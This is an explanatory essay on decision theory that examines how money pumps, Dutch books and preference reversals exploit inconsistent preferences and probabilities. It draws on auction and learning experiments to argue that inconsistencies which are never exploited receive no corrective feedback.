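# Why inconsistencies that are never exploited receive no corrective feedback

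## What is an inconsistency, and when is it exploited?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose, given what it wants and believes. Much of the theory consists of consistency rules, which allow almost any wants and beliefs but rule out certain combinations. An inconsistency, which many writers call incoherence, is a set of preferences, choices or probabilities that breaks these rules and so cannot all be right together. Since the 1920s, one of the best-known reasons for caring about the rules has been that a trader who spots an inconsistency can sometimes exploit it to take the agent's money at no risk. An agent that keeps losing money this way has an obvious reason to change. If no trader ever finds the inconsistency, the agent may never learn from experience that it has a reason to change, and it can remain inconsistent indefinitely.

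### Preferences that run in a circle

An agent prefers A to B when it ranks A above B by its own standards. The most important rule for preferences is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. An agent breaks this rule when its preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Ordinary reasoning can produce cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a story from 1955 about an academic with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige costs only $500. But the academic prefers assistant to full, because the difference is then $1,000, which matters more than the prestige.

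In another example, a cycle is arguably sensible. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a reward for picking the portfolio that ends the year ahead. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B yields $3 million for certain, and C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three. But C beats A five times in nine, because it wins whenever it yields $5 million (1/3) and also when it yields $2 million and A yields $1 million (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). Someone who chooses between two portfolios at a time and wants only to finish ahead should therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

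Butler and Pogrebna also gave students choices between lotteries built on this pattern. In one set of three lotteries, about 60% of the students chose in a cycle, but only 26% repeated the same cycle when asked again. Most of the other sets produced far fewer cycles. Some apparent cycles are probably just variation in how people answer from one time to the next.

Suppose an agent has these cyclic preferences, owns A, and will pay £1 to swap what it owns for anything it prefers. A trader makes it three offers.

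| Offer | Why the agent accepts | It now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | It prefers C to A | C | £1 |
| Swap C for B | It prefers B to C | B | £2 |
| Swap B for A | It prefers A to B | A | £3 |

The agent now has what it started with but is £3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades. A money pump is a sequence of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave it worse off.

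The money pump works only if the agent is willing to pay something for each swap. Gustafsson expects this because a strict preference always has some margin, so the preferred item should be worth some extra amount, perhaps tiny, to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that the agent must also remain willing to pay for the next swap no matter how much it has already spent, so a person who gets fed up after one round can't be exploited further.

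Foresight can also stop the pump. If the agent knows that all three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the dealing, it can reason backwards. Once it holds B it will pay for A, so accepting B means ending up with A, having paid £3. It would rather stop at C, having paid £1, so it refuses B. The trader gets £1 for a swap the agent was happy to make. Gustafsson accepts that the standard pump fails against such an agent, and constructs other sequences of offers meant to exploit it.

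### Probabilities that do not add up

Beliefs can also be inconsistent. Probabilities are consistent when they obey three rules. No probability is below zero. A certain truth has probability 1. If two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. It must either rain tomorrow or not, so the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1. An agent that gives 0.6 to each is inconsistent.

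Betting can turn this inconsistency into a financial loss. An agent that thinks rain is 60% likely should regard 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If it also thinks dry weather is 60% likely, it should regard 60p as fair for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. When a bookmaker sells it both tickets, the agent pays £1.20 and collects £1, so it loses 20p whatever the weather. A set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities, but together are certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book. An agent whose probabilities add up to less than 100% can be exploited too. If it gives each outcome 40%, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from it for 80p and collect £1.

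The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that if an agent's betting odds break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. If the odds obey the rules, no finite set of bets guarantees such a loss, provided the bets meet some technical conditions.

Money pumps and Dutch books are both forms of arbitrage, which means making a guaranteed profit by trading on a mismatch between prices or valuations. In a Dutch book the mismatch is within a single agent's valuations, but arbitrage can also exploit a mismatch between agents. For example, two bookmakers may each have consistent odds, but if one sells the rain ticket for 45p and the other sells the no-rain ticket for 45p, anybody can buy both for 90p and collect £1.

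### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Much of the evidence on how people respond to losing money through inconsistency concerns a third kind, the preference reversal. A person chooses one bet over another, and then puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

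- The P bet (P for probability) gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. It is worth $3.95 on average.
- The $ bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. It is worth $3.94 on average.

Many people would rather play the P bet but ask more money for the $ bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did so for every pair in which they had chosen the P bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to a difference in how people price bets and choose between them. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough when the chance of winning is small. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds.

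Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, work through the arithmetic of draining such a person. Say that somebody prefers the P bet but prices it at $3, and prices the $ bet at $5. A trader who owns both bets makes three trades:

1. The trader sells the person the $ bet for $5.
2. The trader offers the P bet in exchange for the $ bet. The person agrees, since they would rather play the P bet.
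3. The trader buys the P bet back for $3.

The trader has both bets again and $2 of the person's money.

In May 1968, after an experiment, Lichtenstein talked a student through these trades, using points as the stakes. The conversation survives on tape as Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*. According to the transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic later published, the student had chosen the P bet three times out of three, but valued it at 400 points and the $ bet at 550. He agreed to pay 550 points for the $ bet and to swap it for the P bet, then remarked that he was losing money. He still agreed to sell the P bet for 401 points, which left him 149 points down.

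The opening trade works only if the person will pay the price they named, but in this experiment and the one with 173 students, the researchers had asked for selling prices. People tend to demand more for a bet they own than they would pay to get it. Someone who wants $5 to sell the $ bet but would pay only $2.50 for it still shows a preference reversal, yet the three trades above would leave them 50 cents ahead.

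### Exploitable and exploited

That last person has an inconsistency, but the usual trick doesn't work on them. Having an inconsistency, being exploitable and being exploited are easily confused, and most of the argument over whether experience corrects inconsistency depends on distinguishing them.

An agent has an inconsistency when its preferences, choices or probabilities conflict. The inconsistency is exploitable if some sequence of offers would make the agent lose for certain, given how it would respond to each one. This depends only on the agent, so an inconsistency can be exploitable even if nobody ever makes those offers. It is exploited only when the agent has received such a sequence and taken it.

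An inconsistent agent need not be exploitable by betting at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent with incoherent probabilities can always prevent the sure loss by refusing to bet. Nor need an exploitable agent ever be exploited, since a bookmaker clever enough to do it may never turn up. The encyclopedia does describe a setting in which the gap closes. The agent must announce its odds and accept any bet at those odds, on either side, against an opponent who plays to win and makes no mistakes. There inconsistent odds do lead to an actual loss. Few people ever find themselves in that position. (How much consistency an agent needs before no realistic opponent can drain it is a harder matter.)

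An inconsistency is exploited only when the agent is offered the right bets. If a customer buys both tickets from the agent that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, instead of selling them to it, the agent collects £1.20, pays out £1 and makes a certain profit of 20p from its inconsistency. If the agent is only ever offered the rain ticket, it pays 60p and either wins 40p or loses 60p, like any other gambler. It could not learn from that result that its two probabilities clash.

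The order and number of offers also matter for the agent with cyclic preferences. If it holds A and a trader offers B, it declines and loses nothing. If it gets a single offer of C, it pays £1 for something it likes better, a price it thought worth paying. If it then pays another £1 to swap C for B, it has spent £2 and holds an item it likes less than A.

No one has to plan the exploitation. Three shopkeepers who have never met could each make the agent one of the offers in the table, and it would still lose £3. The agent can also lose money to random offers, if it receives enough of them. Whichever item it holds, it will pay to swap that item for exactly one of the other two. If each offer is equally likely to be for either of those two, then on average the agent accepts half the offers and completes a losing round every six. An agent that receives only one such offer in its life never completes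 a round.

Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call their subjects irrational because, they argued, mental shortcuts save effort and may lead to results not much worse than the best available. A person who relies on these shortcuts assumes that the world, unlike the experiment, is not designed to exploit them.

### Inconsistency and error

An inconsistency is different from a factual mistake, as Arkes and colleagues illustrate with beliefs about AIDS. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is consistent but disastrously wrong. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view and did not introduce timely treatment, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result. Someone who thinks there is a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it does not is very nearly right but inconsistent, because the two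 probabilities add up to 100.9%.

An inconsistent person can lose much less by betting than a consistent person with a false belief. The inconsistent person would pay £1.009 for a pair of tickets that return £1, losing just under a penny. The consistent person would pay 99p for a ticket that pays out only if HIV is not the cause of AIDS, and would lose all of it. A bookmaker needs to know only the inconsistent person's two probabilities to profit from them, but has to know or correctly guess what causes AIDS to profit from the false belief. A false belief about a disease can also do harm when no bookmaker is involved.

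An inconsistency guarantees that at least one number is wrong, since 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain cannot both be correct, but it doesn't show which number to change. The person at 99.9% and 1% could become consistent by cutting the 1% to 0.1%, which would be an improvement. Cutting the 99.9% to 99% would also restore consistency, but it would move that belief slightly further from the truth.

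Coherence and accuracy may still go together in practice. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked poker novices, occasional players and experts to judge probabilities in poker and in a formally equivalent task with urns. More coherent judges were also more accurate, both across groups and across individuals. Zhu and colleagues ran this larger test partly because earlier studies had found no such link. Poker suits the comparison because every question has a right answer that can be calculated.

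## Why would experience correct only what it punishes?

Economists have studied how people lose their inconsistencies mainly by looking at markets. In the 1980s and 1990s, as experiments found more and more people breaking the consistency rules, many economists replied that people stop doing so with practice. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, describes their argument that the decisions that matter most to economics are ones in which people can discover and correct their mistakes.

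Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, asked what in a market could correct people's errors. In the markets that economists usually study in the laboratory, a trader learns little beyond the price and whether their own bid succeeded. They argued that the most credible way for this feedback to correct errors is by making them costly. Their market discipline hypothesis, which builds on their earlier paper *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), is that as a market repeats, people tend to correct the errors that have cost them something. It predicts no particular change in errors that cost nothing, and an auction allows many such errors.

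### Six ways to bid wrongly

Loomes and colleagues use a kth-price auction, in which several people each bid for one unit of the same item. The auctioneer sets the price at the kth-highest bid, where k is chosen in advance. Everyone who bid more than this price pays it and gets one unit. If k is 3, the two highest bidders buy, and both pay the third-highest bid.

In this kind of auction, people do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. A buyer's bid determines only whether they buy, because somebody else's bid sets the price. Someone who values the item at £4 and bids £4 will never pay more than £4.

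Suppose the item is a lottery ticket, and a bidder called Joan would choose £5 over the ticket but the ticket over £3. She is indifferent at £4, so £4 is her true valuation. A bid of £6 would contradict these choices, much as a preference reversal does. A bid of £2 would contradict them too. Her bid, her valuation and the price can fall in six different orders.

| Order, highest first | Joan's bid | Price | What happens | Cost of the wrong bid |
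|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid, price, valuation | £6 | £5 | She pays £5 for a ticket worth £4 to her | £1 |
| Valuation, price, bid | £2 | £3 | She misses a ticket worth £4 to her that sold for £3 | £1 |
| Price, bid, valuation | £6 | £7 | She does not buy, and would not want to at £7 | Nothing |
| Bid, valuation, price | £6 | £3 | She buys for £3, as she would have with a £4 bid | Nothing |
| Valuation, bid, price | £2 | £1 | She buys for £1, as she would have with a £4 bid | Nothing |
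| Price, valuation, bid | £2 | £5 | She does not buy, and would not want to at £5 | Nothing |

The wrong bid costs Joan something only when the price lands between her bid and her valuation. (The second row treats the price as fixed, but with few bidders, a higher bid from Joan might have pushed it up.) In the other four rows she gets the same result as if she had bid £4, so she sees no sign that anything is wrong.

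Even a costly error may lead to only a partial correction. Under the hypothesis, Joan should lower her bid after paying £5 for the ticket, but not necessarily straight to £4. If she lowers it to £4.80 and the price stays at £5, she stops buying the ticket and so stops losing money. Her bid is still 80p too high, but she has no further reason to change it.

### Only the price-setter has to be nearly right

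If people keep correcting their costly errors, the auction can reach a point where nobody is making one, which Loomes and colleagues call an equilibrium. For example, suppose there are five bidders and k is 3, so the price is the third-highest bid, £5.50.

| True valuation | Bid | Result at a price of £5.50 |
|---|---|---|
| £9 | £12 | Buys and gains £3.50 |
| £7 | £8 | Buys and gains £1.50 |
| £5 | £5.50 | Sets the price and does not buy |
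| £4 | £1 | Does not buy |
| £2 | 10p | Does not buy |

All five bids are wrong, but nobody has paid too much or missed a bargain. According to the market discipline hypothesis, the bidders could repeat the auction for years without any pressure to change their bids.

The bidder who sets the price has the least room for error. If the bidder with the £5 valuation offered £4.50, the price would fall to £4.50, and they would see an item they value at £5 sell for less. If they offered £7.50, the price would rise to £7.50, and the bidder with the £7 valuation would buy at a loss. That bidder would then cut their bid, and once it fell below £7.50, the bidder with the £5 valuation would buy at a loss instead. So the price can settle only between £5 and £7, the third-highest and second-highest valuations. With many bidders, neighbouring valuations are usually close together, so the price-setter's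 bid has to be nearly right, while everyone else's only has to be on the right side of the price.

From the outside, such a market looks rational. The people who value the items most get them, at about the price that accurate bids would have produced. Loomes and colleagues therefore distinguish two predictions. Inconsistencies should eventually vanish from market prices, but among individual traders they should only become less common. (In their own experiment, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank over six rounds, while preference reversals hardly declined.)

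*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) makes the same argument for sellers, who lose out only when the price falls between what they ask and what the item is worth to them. It also considers sellers who know that worth only roughly. Someone who values an item at between £3 and £5 cannot tell whether selling it for £3.50 was a mistake. Only a price outside that range can reveal a clear error, so people with vaguer valuations can learn less from the market.

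### Discovering what one wants

The market discipline hypothesis grew out of the more optimistic discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, define Plott's hypothesis as the view that people have coherent underlying preferences, which experiments may not reveal unless people have enough opportunity and incentive to find out which actions best satisfy those preferences. On this view, many biases can affect what people do in an unfamiliar task, but practice and incentives bring them closer to what they want. Plott also gives a role to "sobering and refocusing experiences", a phrase quoted in Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference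 Reversal Phenomenon*.

Both hypotheses assume that Joan has a true valuation of £4 to discover, but they differ in how much she has to learn before she stops. If practice teaches her that the ticket is worth £4 to her and that an honest bid serves her best, she has no reason to bid £6 or £2 at any price, and all six errors disappear. If she learns only from costly errors, she may never correct the other four.

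The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected in 1996 that Plott took rational behaviour for granted and used psychology only to explain departures from it. In Sugden's account, Kahneman compared this to a theory of vision that explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, but the same cue helps them judge distances accurately in clear air. By the same reasoning, consistent behaviour needs explaining as much as inconsistent behaviour does. Market discipline is one explanation, but it works only where errors are costly.

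Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, turned Plott's idea into a formal model and found a similar gap. Their consumer, Alice, has fixed tastes but does not know them. In each period a random selection of goods is available, and she buys whatever she currently believes she will enjoy most. She learns her taste for a good only by consuming it. Given unlimited time, she will learn her taste for everything except the goods she starts out believing she dislikes. She never buys those, so she never finds out if she is wrong. One of the researchers had avoided celeriac for years, assuming it was nasty, then tried it and liked it.

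Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in a later paper also called *Preference Discovery*, ran an online experiment on the same pattern with 646 people. Over 10 or 20 rounds, participants spent a small budget on bread, which was always worth 65 points a unit, and on imaginary fruits worth between 50 and 80. They started with a rough guess at each fruit's value and saw the true value once they had bought one. Participants tried fewer new fruits as the rounds went on, and their choices settled while some guesses were still wrong. They corrected guesses that were too high more often than guesses that were too low, because a low guess discouraged them from buying the fruit. Fruits that rarely came up for sale were also more likely to remain untried.

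Alice's beliefs about her tastes are mistaken but not inconsistent, so this is only a parallel, but it exposes a weak point in the auction argument. Loomes and colleagues count a missed bargain as a costly error, and bidders in their auction can see that error because everybody hears the price. Someone who never tries celeriac also misses out, but has no way to notice. The experiment also shows that settled choices are poor evidence that people have discovered what they want, because they may have stopped trying new things. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, describe the evidence for the discovered preference hypothesis as mixed, although in several experiments people's choices became more rational with experience.

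### How long correction takes

The same reasoning applies outside auctions. Before a loss can correct an inconsistency, the agent has to meet a situation in which the inconsistency affects what it does. The situation must exploit the inconsistency, the agent must notice the loss and trace it to the right cause, and it must then actually change. A simple model puts these steps together:

*corrections per month = encounters per month × chance of exploitation × chance that the agent notices and traces the loss × chance that it then corrects the inconsistency*

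If encounters come at random and the chances stay the same, the average wait for a correction is 1 divided by this rate. The model is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. The first column might describe a dealer who makes a certain kind of trade on most working days, and the second a household that makes a certain kind of decision about once every four years.

| | Frequent trade | Rare decision |
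|---|---|---|
| Encounters per month | 20 | 0.02 |
| Chance of exploitation | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of noticing and tracing the loss | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then correcting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corrections per month | 4.5 | 0.0005 |
| Average wait | About a week | 2,000 months |

The dealer has about a 1% chance of still having the inconsistency after a month. The household would take 167 years on average to correct it, and has a 79% chance of still having it after 40 years. Yet the two are equally willing to change once they understand what went wrong. The dealer's correction rate is 9,000 times higher, mostly because the dealer has 1,000 times as many encounters.

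The model multiplies the steps together, so if any step is zero, no correction occurs. An agent won't correct an inconsistency that nobody ever exploits, however alert it is to losses. Even frequent exploitation won't lead to correction if the agent always blames its losses on bad luck.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The argument so far can support a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that agents remove only the inconsistencies that experience has punished. The weak claim is that experience gives no systematic push towards consistency where it punishes nothing.

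The strong claim also assumes that a correction applies only to the case that caused the loss, and that the agent does not reflect on its own preferences and beliefs. Joan could prove either assumption wrong. After overpaying for one ticket, she might realise that she overvalues long shots in general and lower her bids for all of them, including those that had never lost her money. Or she might notice that her £6 bid conflicts with her preference for £5 in cash and change the bid without having lost any money. Neither case would refute the weak claim, because the first correction began with a loss and the second came from thinking about her preferences rather than from any consequence of acting on them.

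In their 2017 model, Delaney and colleagues similarly assume that consuming one good teaches Alice nothing about any other, and that she changes her beliefs only after a relevant experience. When they relax the first assumption, Alice may lose less from her mistakes, but she does not necessarily learn faster or more completely. The experiment with imaginary fruits cannot test this assumption, because the software updated only the value of the fruit the participant had bought.

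The correction-rate model shows how much the strong claim depends on its extra premises. Suppose that reflection and lessons from other mistakes together add 0.01 corrections a month, or about one every eight years. This makes no noticeable difference for the dealer, but it cuts the household's average wait for a correction from 2,000 months to about 95. The strong claim is weakest for rare inconsistencies, because even a little reflection can produce more corrections than losses do.

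Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky took a position close to the weak claim in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risks. In the passage that Sugden quotes, they wrote that people normally correct their inconsistent preferences once they notice them, but in many situations have no opportunity to discover them. On this view, people need to notice an inconsistency to correct it, but do not need to lose anything by it. Sugden points out that Kahneman and Tversky offered no evidence that people do correct the inconsistencies they notice.

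The market discipline hypothesis is also closer to the weak claim. It predicts no systematic change in a bid that costs nothing, but it doesn't rule out people improving such a bid in some other way. An experiment on the Allais paradox by van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), which Delaney and colleagues cite, offers some support for the weak claim. The paradox is a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people break the standard rules for choosing under risk. Violations became less common with repetition only when people received feedback.

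### Unpunished behaviour can drift

The weak claim leaves open what happens to an unpunished inconsistency. It can change, because an agent that loses nothing from an error also loses nothing if the error grows slightly. If Joan bids £6 when the price is £10, she could raise her bid to £7 or £8 and still lose no money from the error.

One influence that can move people is the price itself. Shaping is the drift of people's valuations towards prices they have seen, even when those prices carry no information. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, gives a simple formula for it:

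*new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid)*

Here θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of the remaining gap to the price that someone closes each round. If θ is 0.1 and the price stays at £8, someone who starts at £4 moves to £4.40 in the next round and £4.76 in the one after.

Shaping is hard to tell apart from learning, because a seller who has asked too much and missed a good price should lower their demand, which also brings it closer to the price. Isoni and colleagues avoided this problem by creating a market in which most sellers could ask too much without losing anything. They gave 60 students a lottery with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9, worth £3.40 on average. The students sold in groups where most of the others held better lotteries, which kept the price between £7 and £9. Nearly all of them sold at a very good price almost every time, even if they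 asked for more than the lottery was worth to them.

Over eight rounds, the students' average asking price rose from £4.64 to £5.67. In comparison groups where everybody held the same lottery, it fell from £4.25 to £3.83. The high prices gave the students no information about the value of their own lottery, whose prizes and chances they could see on the screen.

Isoni and colleagues then moved the same students into groups where everyone held this lottery, so that asking too much could now lose them a sale. The average asking price dropped to £5.35 before the students had seen any new prices. Isoni and colleagues take this as a hint that people have some underlying, if vague, valuation. It also suggests that people can partly undo a drift without first losing by it, which counts a little against the strong claim. But the old prices still had an effect after eight more rounds, when the average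 market price was £4.42, compared with £3.68 in the groups that had never seen the high prices.

Drift can also begin by accident. Tufano asked 200 students, in 32 groups, how much they would want to be paid to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. Each group set its own price in each of six rounds. Tufano had assigned students to groups at random, so if they had been discovering their own tastes, the groups' prices should not have diverged. Differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in what students asked for in the first round and 57% by the sixth, more than differences within groups did.

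## Which inconsistencies go unpunished?

The prices set by Tufano's groups of vinegar drinkers could drift apart because nothing that happened to the drinkers showed any group's price to be wrong. Outside the laboratory, an inconsistency can go unpunished for four main reasons. The situation that exploits it may be rare, that situation may occur only once, the loss may be too small to matter, or the agent may never see the loss. Several of these reasons can apply to the same inconsistency.

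Most of the relevant research concerns mistakes in general, such as false beliefs and bad habits, rather than inconsistencies. It still applies, because a loss that never happens, or that nobody notices, cannot correct either kind of error. But inconsistencies can sometimes be easier to find than false beliefs, because people can detect them by comparing their own judgments, without new information about the world.

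### Rare exploitation

Exploiting an inconsistency usually takes more than one offer, and the right offers may seldom coincide. The agent that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain will pay 60p for either £1 ticket. Suppose it meets a seller of rain tickets on one day in ten and, independently, a seller of no-rain tickets on one day in ten. It loses 20p for certain when it buys both tickets, but that happens on only one day in 100.

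The agent has a 99% chance of not buying both on any one day, so its chance of going 50 days without buying both is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| Days | Chance of no certain loss | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 60% | 9% |
| 100 | 37% | 26% |
| 300 | 5% | 80% |

The last column matters because people may dismiss a single loss as a fluke. An AI system with millions of users could have more than 300 encounters almost at once, but a person might take years.

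The agent also loses money on days when it buys a single ticket. The two tickets together are worth £1 and cost £1.20, so if it buys equal numbers of each, it loses an average of 10p a ticket. This loss is hard to notice because each ticket either gains it 40p or loses it 60p. If it rains half the time, luck typically shifts the average over 100 tickets by about 5p in either direction, so the 10p loss is only starting to stand out. At one ticket every five days, buying that many takes about 500 days. Even then, the agent would know only that it was paying too much, not that its two probabilities were inconsistent.

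A rare loss doesn't happen sooner just because it is large. For example, a habit that earns £1 on 99 occasions out of 100 and costs £200 on the other would lose about £1 per occasion on average. After 50 occasions, though, about 60% of the people with this habit would have gained £50 and lost nothing.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people choose when they can rely only on their own experience. In the study, 100 students chose between gambles for points that they later exchanged for money. Half the students read a description of the prizes and probabilities. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one to play for real.

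| Choice | Chose the gamble with the rare result: read a description | Chose it: sampled results |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32, or a certain gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| A 2.5% chance of winning 32, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Students who learned by sampling were much more willing to risk a rare loss and much less interested in a rare prize. They behaved as if rare events were less likely than they were.

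One reason is that the students sampled so little. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times each, and the chance of missing a one-in-ten result in seven presses is 48%. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who had seen fewer losses than expected took the risk, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen at least the expected number. Students also gave more weight to recent results, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

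Hertwig and colleagues suggest that something similar may divide doctors from parents. About one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents can read that figure online. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children knows it too, but has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure.

Researchers disagree about how much of the underweighting of rare events is psychological. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a 2006 challenge from Fox and Hadar, who attributed the effect to people drawing samples in which rare events are missing or too few. The answer makes little difference to what experience corrects, because someone who has never experienced a loss and someone who has experienced it but given it too little weight both have little reason to change.

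The experiment was not about inconsistency. One group of students read the descriptions and another pressed the buttons, so nobody contradicted themselves, and a student who had never seen the loss of 32 had made a reasonable choice on the evidence. But the result suggests that a rare exploit will probably influence people even less than its probability and the size of the loss would justify.

### Decisions that come only once

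The academic choosing among three contracts will accept one, and other people will get the other two jobs. If the academic later realises that their preferences were circular, they will have no second set of contracts to apply the lesson to.

The number of times a situation repeats limits how much even a perfect learner can gain. Suppose an agent's inconsistency has a 50% chance of being exploited on each occasion, and the agent corrects itself completely after its first loss.

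| Times the decision comes up | Average losses without learning | Average losses with perfect learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.00 |

Learning prevents nine out of ten losses if the decision comes up 20 times, but none if it comes up only once, because the agent learns after the loss has already happened. The agent may well correct its preferences afterwards, but the correction will never affect what it does.

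Unique decisions are one of four obstacles to learning that Tversky and Kahneman (1986) list in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Their paper is about inconsistency, including the way people reverse their choices when somebody describes the same options differently. They were replying to economists who expected experience to remove such behaviour. Learning, they argued, needs accurate and immediate feedback about which response suits which situation, and managers, entrepreneurs and politicians often lack it:

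- Results come late, and are hard to trace to a particular action.
- Chance makes the feedback unreliable, especially when unlikely outcomes matter.
- People often cannot find out what would have happened if they had decided differently.
- Most important decisions are unique.

Someone choosing a pension faces all four obstacles to feedback. They choose in their thirties and see the result in their sixties, after decades of good and bad luck in the markets. They may never know how another plan would have done, and they cannot start again.

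Tversky and Kahneman accepted that learning happens and tends to make people more efficient. But they thought that anyone who says experience will remove a particular error should have to show that the conditions for learning are present.

How often a decision comes up also depends on how narrowly one describes it. The academic may never again choose between three contracts, but may often ignore small differences in price and then care about large ones when buying a car or renting a flat. If a lesson from one of these choices carries over to the others, the choice of contract is less of a one-off than it looks. People can also draw on other people's experience, as when a family that sells one house in 20 years hires an estate agent who sells one every week. However, Tversky and Kahneman doubted that groups solve the problem, and thought the conditions for learning in organisations were "hardly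 better" than for individuals.

### Inconsistencies that cost almost nothing

Many mistakes do little harm because small departures from the best choice usually change the outcome very little. For example, if a cinema sells 200 − 10*p* tickets at a price of *p* pounds, and extra customers add nothing to its costs, it makes the most money by charging £10, when 100 people come.

| Price | Tickets sold | Takings | Loss from the wrong price |
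|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 100 | £1,000 | Nothing |
| £10.10 | 99 | £999.90 | 10p |
| £11 | 90 | £990 | £10 |
| £12 | 80 | £960 | £40 |

The £1 error is ten times as large as the 10p error but costs 100 times as much, because the loss grows with the square of the error.

The same is roughly true whenever the payoff rises smoothly to a peak and falls away on the other side. Let *V(x)* be the payoff from choosing *x*, let *x\** be the best choice, and let *d* be a small error. A standard approximation gives:

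*V(x\* + d) ≈ V(x\*) + V′(x\*) × d + ½ × V″(x\*) × d²*

*V′* is the slope of the payoff curve and *V″* measures how sharply it bends. At the peak the slope is zero, so the middle term disappears. *V″* is negative there because the curve bends downwards, so the remaining term is a loss proportional to *d²*, which is tiny when *d* is small.

Joan's auction follows the same rule, although each of her possible losses is just the difference between the price and what the ticket is worth to her. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere between nothing and £10, and Joan's bid does not affect it. If her bid is wrong by £*d*, the price lands between her bid and her valuation with probability *d*/10, and the error then costs her an average of £*d*/2. Her average loss per auction is therefore £*d²*/20. If she bids £6 for a ticket worth £4 to her, the error costs her money in one auction out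 of five, and she loses an average of 20p per auction. If she bids £4.20, it costs her money in one auction out of 50, and she loses an average of a fifth of a penny per auction. With a smaller error, she gets feedback less often and loses less money each time she gets it.

She might reasonably leave a small error alone. If working out exactly what the ticket is worth would take an hour, and she values that hour at £10, correcting the £6 bid would pay for itself after 50 auctions and correcting the £4.20 bid after 5,000.

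The squared loss applies to an agent in ordinary business, where nobody has chosen the prices it meets with its mistakes in mind. It does not protect the agent from deliberate exploitation. If an agent gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, a bookmaker can sell it a pair of £1 tickets, one on each outcome, and make 20p. If it gives 0.51 to each, the bookmaker makes 2p. An error one tenth the size therefore loses the agent one tenth as much per pair, rather than one hundredth, and the bookmaker can make up the difference by selling ten times as many tickets.

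The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that errors that cost each person very little can still have large effects on the economy. They called this theory near-rationality and presented it in *Can small deviations from rationality make significant differences to economic equilibria?* According to Tversky and Kahneman's summary, these errors include some common responses to economic change that cost individuals too little for them to learn from and give nobody an opportunity for arbitrage.

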